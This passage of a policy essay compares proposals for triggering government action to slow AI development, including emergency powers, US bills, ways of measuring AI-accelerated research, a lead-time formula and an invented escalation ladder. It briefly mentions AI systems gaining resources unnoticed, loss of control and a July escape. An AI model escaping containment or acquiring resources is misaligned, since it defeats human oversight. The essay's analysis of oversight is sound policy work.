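They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. This is a good reason to also have a trigger that comes before the incident.

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, proposes that governments create emergency powers that take effect automatically when predefined conditions are met. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict their operations and open communication channels with other governments. Courts and strict transparency rules would guard against misuse. Each government would have to define its own triggers, perhaps by adding AI to its national risk register.

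For international action, Chatham House recommends that diplomats draft treaties before a crisis. Governments would agree on the main obligations in advance and divide the rest into parts they could match to the emergency. Its example is an American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration, which was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The draft sped up the agreement once governments wanted one, but it went unused until then. The case is therefore no evidence that a ready text creates the will to act, and Chatham House accepts that this would still depend on the politics of the moment. Such drafts would still make MacAskill's one-month convention much more realistic.

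A proposal for China begins earlier than the others. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) applies to AI the four phases of emergency response in Chinese law: preventing and preparing for emergencies, monitoring for signs of one, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. China's national emergency plan already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidelines sort AI incidents into four levels of severity.

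Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require policies like those that Western AI companies have adopted. In the prevention phase, a developer would announce its tests, its thresholds and the measures tied to each threshold. In the monitoring phase, it would run the tests at set intervals. Zhang and colleagues compare this approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with two warning levels. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face limits on development or release. The yellow line allows a modest response to weak evidence, an option Anthropic gave up when it removed its lower research threshold. But the lines Zhang and colleagues describe concern cyberattacks, biological threats and loss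 of control. These lines would trigger a response to fast progress only once it had produced a model with one of these dangers.

### When research speeds up and nothing goes wrong

A company's research could triple in speed without anyone being hacked or hurt, so incident-reporting laws would not necessarily require the company to report it. Zhang and colleagues report that California requires notice within 24 hours of incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Faster research alone would not obviously count as either kind of incident.

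Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI estimate when their models might pass the highest risk level they have defined, so that authorities can plan ahead. They do this even if no incident has occurred. If research accelerates, the estimated date should move closer, and a regulator could treat a large change as a warning.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes small steps. Developers would quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. If rapid autonomous improvement towards catastrophic capabilities became possible, they would also protect critical software from theft by people and AI systems. These steps suit an uncertain warning because they are worth taking even if the acceleration stops. But a disclosure could prompt no action, as happened with the Atrocities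 Watchlist, unless somebody in government has a duty to read it and call a meeting.

The trigger is harder to define in proposals for a joint slowdown. An earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have used tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that companies should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Such a large majority was possible partly because each expert could decide what "sufficiently" meant.

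Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would avoid much of this difficulty by slowing research after every major new model. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each significantly more capable model.

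The wait can begin without proof that AI progress is accelerating, but someone must judge whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that the rule covers every small improvement.

A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and an acceleration warning would be a natural trigger for doing so. For example, the agency could set the wait at 60 days in normal times and 120 days when outside reviewers estimate that the pace of progress has tripled. Companies could plan for both, and the wait would shorten again if the estimate fell. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed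 limit’ on AI* (2026), but the company would decide by how much.

Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. This differs in tone from Anthropic's June post, in which the company wanted the world to have the option of pausing. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic considers a verified international pause desirable but out of reach for now.

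Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, without waiting for a trigger. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries would then negotiate an international slowdown along with others. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. His plan avoids arguments over whether AI has crossed a threshold and, unlike most others, includes a condition for resuming development. But it requires the most demanding step immediately, before anyone knows how China will respond, and American officials have shown little sign of wanting to take it.

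### The official position in December 2026

The US government has already held back AI models without any published trigger. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials found that it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. The administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so companies could not easily tell what would lead to the next restriction.

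The White House has since added voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

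Like regular meetings, these deadlines don't depend on anyone declaring an emergency. Anyone will be able to check in January whether the companies have hired their auditors. The auditors could then help measure acceleration, but hiring them does not commit the government to act on what they find.

The US government has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline would be useful after another escape like the one in July, but a gradual acceleration would give neither side an obvious moment to use it.

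Three serious proposals in Congress would go further, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would turn the administration's current practice into law. But a rule that applies only to releases could miss the models that matter most for acceleration, because a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research for months.

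Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. The first version, from July, had sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, it would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte, her Republican partner, has not formally joined it.

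The SAFE AI Act deals with acceleration most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing new models. It could also require a given level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

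The bill's three sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November and asked for comments on the coming text. By early December they had a discussion draft. The present Congress ends in early January, and members would have to reintroduce any unfinished bills in the next one.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. At twice the normal rate of progress, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic in October, AI would advance as much in those 18 months as it normally would in three years.

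The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Jacobs describes these orders as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That description fits an incident well but acceleration poorly, since a company whose research has doubled in speed may have no single model that is an immediate danger to anyone. If the limits on growth are among the delayed measures, the government could respond quickly to an incident but only slowly to acceleration, which is harder to recognise and may leave less time. Congress could reduce this gap by making companies report their rate of progress from the first month, which requires much less preparation than setting limits.

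Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill in October. It would apply only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and feared that it could make dangerous releases even harder to prevent. This threshold is also hard to apply to acceleration, because an official would have to show how faster research would lead to a particular catastrophe. Amodei's five principles, published six weeks later, are considerably more demanding.

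### Triggers and ways of standing down

The table compares the main proposals. A dash marks a point that the statements and published summaries leave open.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | Start of the intelligence explosion, with benchmarks as a guide | Expert panel, but – on who appoints it | One-month US pause and treaty talks | After a month, unless extended; – on the test for extending |
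| Anthropic's June post | Other frontier developers verifiably slow down; – on the rate of progress | – | Anthropic expects to slow or pause too | – |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | – | – | Governments develop tools for slowing AI | – |
| RAND study by Somani and colleagues | Loss-of-control incident; – on the threshold | – | Escalation, reporting and containment | – |
| Chatham House's emergency powers | Conditions that each government defines | National government, under court scrutiny | Data demands and temporary restrictions | Restrictions are temporary; – on when they end |
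| China proposal by Zhang and colleagues | Dangerous capability found in tests | Developers, under rules set by regulators | Safeguards announced in advance | – |
| Amodei's waiting period | Each significantly more capable model | An agency can lengthen the wait | No use of the model to improve AI for 60 to 90 days | When the wait runs out |
| Lifland's early pause | None, starts as soon as possible | US government | Pause in AI research, talks with China | Slow restart if China is set on racing |
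| White House accord | Calendar dates | Companies, voluntarily | Safety teams and outside auditors | – |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval | When the regulator approves |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Model judged dangerous | Commerce Department regulator | Government can block the model | – |
| SAFE AI Act, emergency orders | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary | Order to halt | – |
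| SAFE AI Act, growth limits | – | CAISI | Limits on capability growth or on development inputs | – |

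## Setting an AI trigger early enough for the response to arrive

Most of these proposals do not specify what would count as evidence of acceleration. The easiest thing to measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power.

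Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. If AI doubles the pace of improvement, the same drop will take about one year. A threshold based on training compute alone therefore goes out of date fastest during the acceleration it is supposed to detect. It would not detect any change if a company's models improved quickly while its training runs stayed the same size.

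Anthropic has proposed lowering the training-compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. The investor David Sacks objects that the lower threshold would eventually cover small startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Compute can still help decide which companies must report to a regulator, but detecting whether AI is speeding up research requires other measures.

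### Measuring the speed-up

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended research problems and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. A model that matched the best human expert with half the computing power would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the human experts' cost.

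This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models on the quality of their final results instead, performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. A planner could use the same test to argue either for declaring an emergency or for carrying on as usual.

Capability indexes combine many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

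The estimated speed-up in AI progress depends heavily on when the analyst assumes it began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic calculated in the spring that progress had sped up 1.86 times if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times if it changed with the next model, Opus 4.6.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Equal drops in loss need not bring equal gains in ability, so this doesn't mean that AI progress is seven times as fast. OpenAI also tested on text from its own codebase, so the figure may partly reflect an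 improvement specific to code.

Loss also doesn't capture the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

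Staff productivity is a closer measure of what people fear, but it is hard to convert into a rate of progress. Kwa (2026) inferred from the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled its researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model made staff about four times as productive, and thought that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. The reported fourfold gain is therefore close to what Redwood thinks is needed, but only about a tenth of what Anthropic thinks is needed.

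Productivity figures from staff surveys are weaker still. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR asked for other evidence that would change earlier.

### Evidence that companies hold

Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model, but Anthropic acknowledged in June that these benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. The evidence needed to judge this is in unreleased models, experiment logs and records of whether people or AI did the work. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and wants them to publish data that would help outsiders judge whether an intelligence explosion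 is likely.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A government can't count on every company to publish such figures, especially when they might trigger a restriction.

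In September, Anthropic proposed tracking three things: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures and describes its plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk staff.

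Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the last of these measurements in detail. A company would log every computing job, with its owner, chips and data, and sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. Every two weeks it could publish the totals, with descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects classed as not advancing capabilities, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen warn that a determined company could still cheat, for example by using computers elsewhere or mislabelling capabilities research. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

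Reports every two weeks would save a lot of time. METR's staff began work at Anthropic on 12 August and published their assessment on 5 November, almost three months later.

### The lead-time rule

After a measured quantity crosses a trigger, officials still have to detect the change, convene, decide and act, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose these steps take *T* months in all and the quantity doubles every *D* months. If the quantity is *X* when it crosses the trigger, it will be *X* × 2^(*T*/*D*) by the time the response takes effect. To keep it from passing a dangerous level *L*, officials must set the trigger no higher than *L* × 2^(−*T*/*D*).

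The table shows where the trigger must sit, as a percentage of the level to be avoided.

| Time needed to respond (*T*) | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 6 months | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 4 months | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| 12 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 18 months | 35% | 13% | 2% |

The doubling time can also shorten while officials are responding, particularly if AI is helping to improve AI. Suppose it falls from three months to one and a half after the first two months of a four-month response. The quantity then grows by a factor of 2^(2/3) in the first two months and 2^(4/3) in the next two, or fourfold, so the trigger should have been set at 25 percent of the dangerous level. If officials had set it at 40 percent, the quantity would be almost 60 percent above the dangerous level when their response took effect.

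These illustrative figures assume smooth exponential growth (apart from the one change in speed), a known dangerous level, a measure that tracks the danger, and a response that stops the growth at once. Real data make the trigger much harder to set. With a four-month response, the confidence interval for TasteVal's doubling time, 1.7 to 5 months, puts the trigger between 20 and 57 percent of the dangerous level. The 14.6-month doubling time for final results puts it at 83 percent. Nobody knows what level of skill at choosing experiments would be dangerous, either.

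If a measure rises by a steady number of points, planners would subtract the expected rise from the level to be avoided, instead of multiplying. Anthropic's two estimates of the index's recent trend were 28.8 and 67.4 points a year. In four months the index would rise by about 10 points on the lower estimate and 22 on the higher, so the trigger would have to be set that far below that level.

The rule gives officials a strong reason to prepare responses in advance. If the quantity doubles every three months, cutting the response time from four months to one moves the trigger from 40 to 79 percent of the dangerous level. Officials can then wait for much better evidence before they do anything expensive. Under the cost-loss rule, a trigger at 40 percent may justify only modest steps, because the danger is less certain then.

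Some responses take so long that they have to begin without a trigger. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, for example, have an 18-month delay. If Congress waited for a warning before passing the act, and the quantity being monitored doubled every three months, the warning would have to come at 2 percent of the dangerous level, when there would probably be little to see.

### Triggers that do not wait for harm

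Under most laws on AI incidents, a company doesn't have to report until someone has been harmed. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined what such rules would miss. They wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents to see how each would be classified and on what evidence.

The criteria first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within the rules at all. They then cover a few events that always escalate, links to earlier incidents, the kind and severity of the harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. The results were:

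- **Five escalated**, meaning that they needed international coordination. One was a cyber-espionage campaign that Chinese state-sponsored hackers ran with Claude's help.
- **Two led to an alert**, which means sharing information or offering support. In one of them, researchers found an exposed database of email addresses and access tokens on a platform for AI agents.
- **Three were discarded.** One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

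Gomez and colleagues both wrote the criteria and judged the cases, so the exercise shows how the criteria sort incidents, not how often they sort them correctly. Two of the five escalations look doubtful. The team escalated mass-produced sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots because of their severity, but on its numerical scales neither reached the required level in any category of harm.

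Gomez and colleagues make a stronger case for acting before harm occurs. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would likewise escalate at once if a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, if someone stole a model's weights or if a developer lost control of a model. California's law counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows, and the developer may never learn whether such harm has occurred.

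They give three conditions that together justify escalating before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the harm. A rapid acceleration of AI research could easily meet the first and third conditions, and people disagree mainly about whether it would meet the second.

Unlike the theft of a model, acceleration has no obvious starting event. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with harms that continue at a low level across a large population, which they call standing conditions. OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm that went off whenever such harm existed would sound constantly, but if officials waited for one sufficiently serious incident, they might never raise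 the alarm.

Gomez and colleagues suggest triggering on an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. The same method suits acceleration, although none of their ten incidents involved it and their eight criteria would probably exclude a speed-up that hurt nobody. Officials would define a normal pace of progress and act when a company departed from it by more than a set amount. They would have to agree on that baseline first, or each developer would in effect choose its own.

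### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below is an invented example for the US government. Suppose officials want to be able to slow AI development before it reaches eight times its normal pace, meaning its pace in the years before AI did much of the research. Suppose also that the pace doubles every six months, and that the measures at the three levels take twelve, six and two months to put in place. Under the lead-time rule, the triggers are two, four and about six times the normal pace.

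| | Level 1: watch | Level 2: prepare | Level 3: slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Outside evaluators cannot rule out twice the normal pace at a leading company | Best estimate of four times the normal pace, from at least two kinds of measure | Best estimate of six times the normal pace, or a company shuts out evaluators during level 2 |
| Decider | Director of CAISI | Commerce secretary | President, advised by an expert panel |
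| Deadline | 14 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Options | Evaluators in every leading company, compute reports every two weeks, better protection of model weights | A 120-day wait before a new model does AI research, a draft agreement with China, a rehearsal of level 3 | Less computing power for capabilities research, MacAskill's one-month pause, or no action with written reasons |
| Exit rule | Lapses after a year unless evaluators renew it in writing | Two quarterly estimates in a row below three times the normal pace | Lapses after 30 days unless the president renews it, and limits come off in monthly steps |

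Level 1 applies if evaluators merely cannot rule out a doubling, because its steps do little harm if the warning is wrong. METR's findings on Anthropic would already have met this condition in November. The higher levels depend on a best estimate because their options require companies to give up more. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power, and few companies would accept that cut on a mere possibility.

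If the pace doubled every three months instead of six, the rule would put the level 2 trigger at twice the normal pace and the level 1 trigger at half the normal pace, so level 1 would have to begin before any acceleration appeared. Since the level 1 steps are useful anyway, Congress could start them now and keep triggers for the other two levels. The government would also need new legal powers for much of levels 2 and 3.

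The exit rules must account for progress that companies make but don't use during a slowdown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that a company could use all of this progress once the limit ended and return close to its original path. Lifting the limits in steps would spread out that jump and give evaluators a chance to stop if the first step produced a surprise. A slow pace under level 3 is not evidence that the danger has passed, because the limits may be causing it, just as the arrival of observers can stop a killing.

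### Where the ladder fails

Kaplan's charts include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic had not released by early December. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If officials could test only models three months behind the newest, and the relevant ability doubled every three months, they would measure half the newest model's ability.

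Evaluators inside the company would shorten that delay, but only if the company showed them every model. Even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Compute reports offer a partial check, because an auditor could ask about a large training run that matches no model on the company's list. But this check would not catch a model trained on computers that don't appear in the company's logs.

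Companies could dispute whether a trigger has been reached. Of Anthropic's two estimates from the spring, one (1.86) falls just below level 1 and the other (4.28) just above level 2. They differ only in the date at which the trend changes. Officials would have to settle the data, baseline and method of analysis before the figures came in, because afterwards every company would know which method would let it avoid a restriction.

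People can disagree as much about the cause of a speed-up as about its size. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. But the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's models also doubled once, in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through problems. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 could be the same improvement arriving later. Epoch AI also found that industry-wide progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

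If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace may stay at about twice its old rate, and level 2 would never begin. If AI is the main cause, the pace could keep rising, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. This uncertainty is manageable at level 1, where the steps are the same either way. At level 3, a company would have good reason to insist that its speed-up was a one-off. Experts might not settle the question within 72 hours, in which case the president would have to decide without an agreed explanation.

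American limits would not bind a Chinese company, and monitoring large computing clusters may not reveal what it is doing. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on such monitoring, because a cluster too small to attract inspectors might soon be able to train a dangerous model. A commenter there points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have needed more computing power. Even so, as algorithms improve, inspectors will have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

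Stolen algorithms would make this worse. If American companies kept discovering better methods during a level 3 slowdown without using them, a rival that stole them could use them first. A rival government that knew the thresholds could also time its largest effort for the month when American companies slowed down. The 30-day limit caps the loss, but it also makes level 3 too short to achieve much unless the other country slows down too. Better protection of model weights at level 1 and a draft agreement at level 2 are useful whether or not it does.
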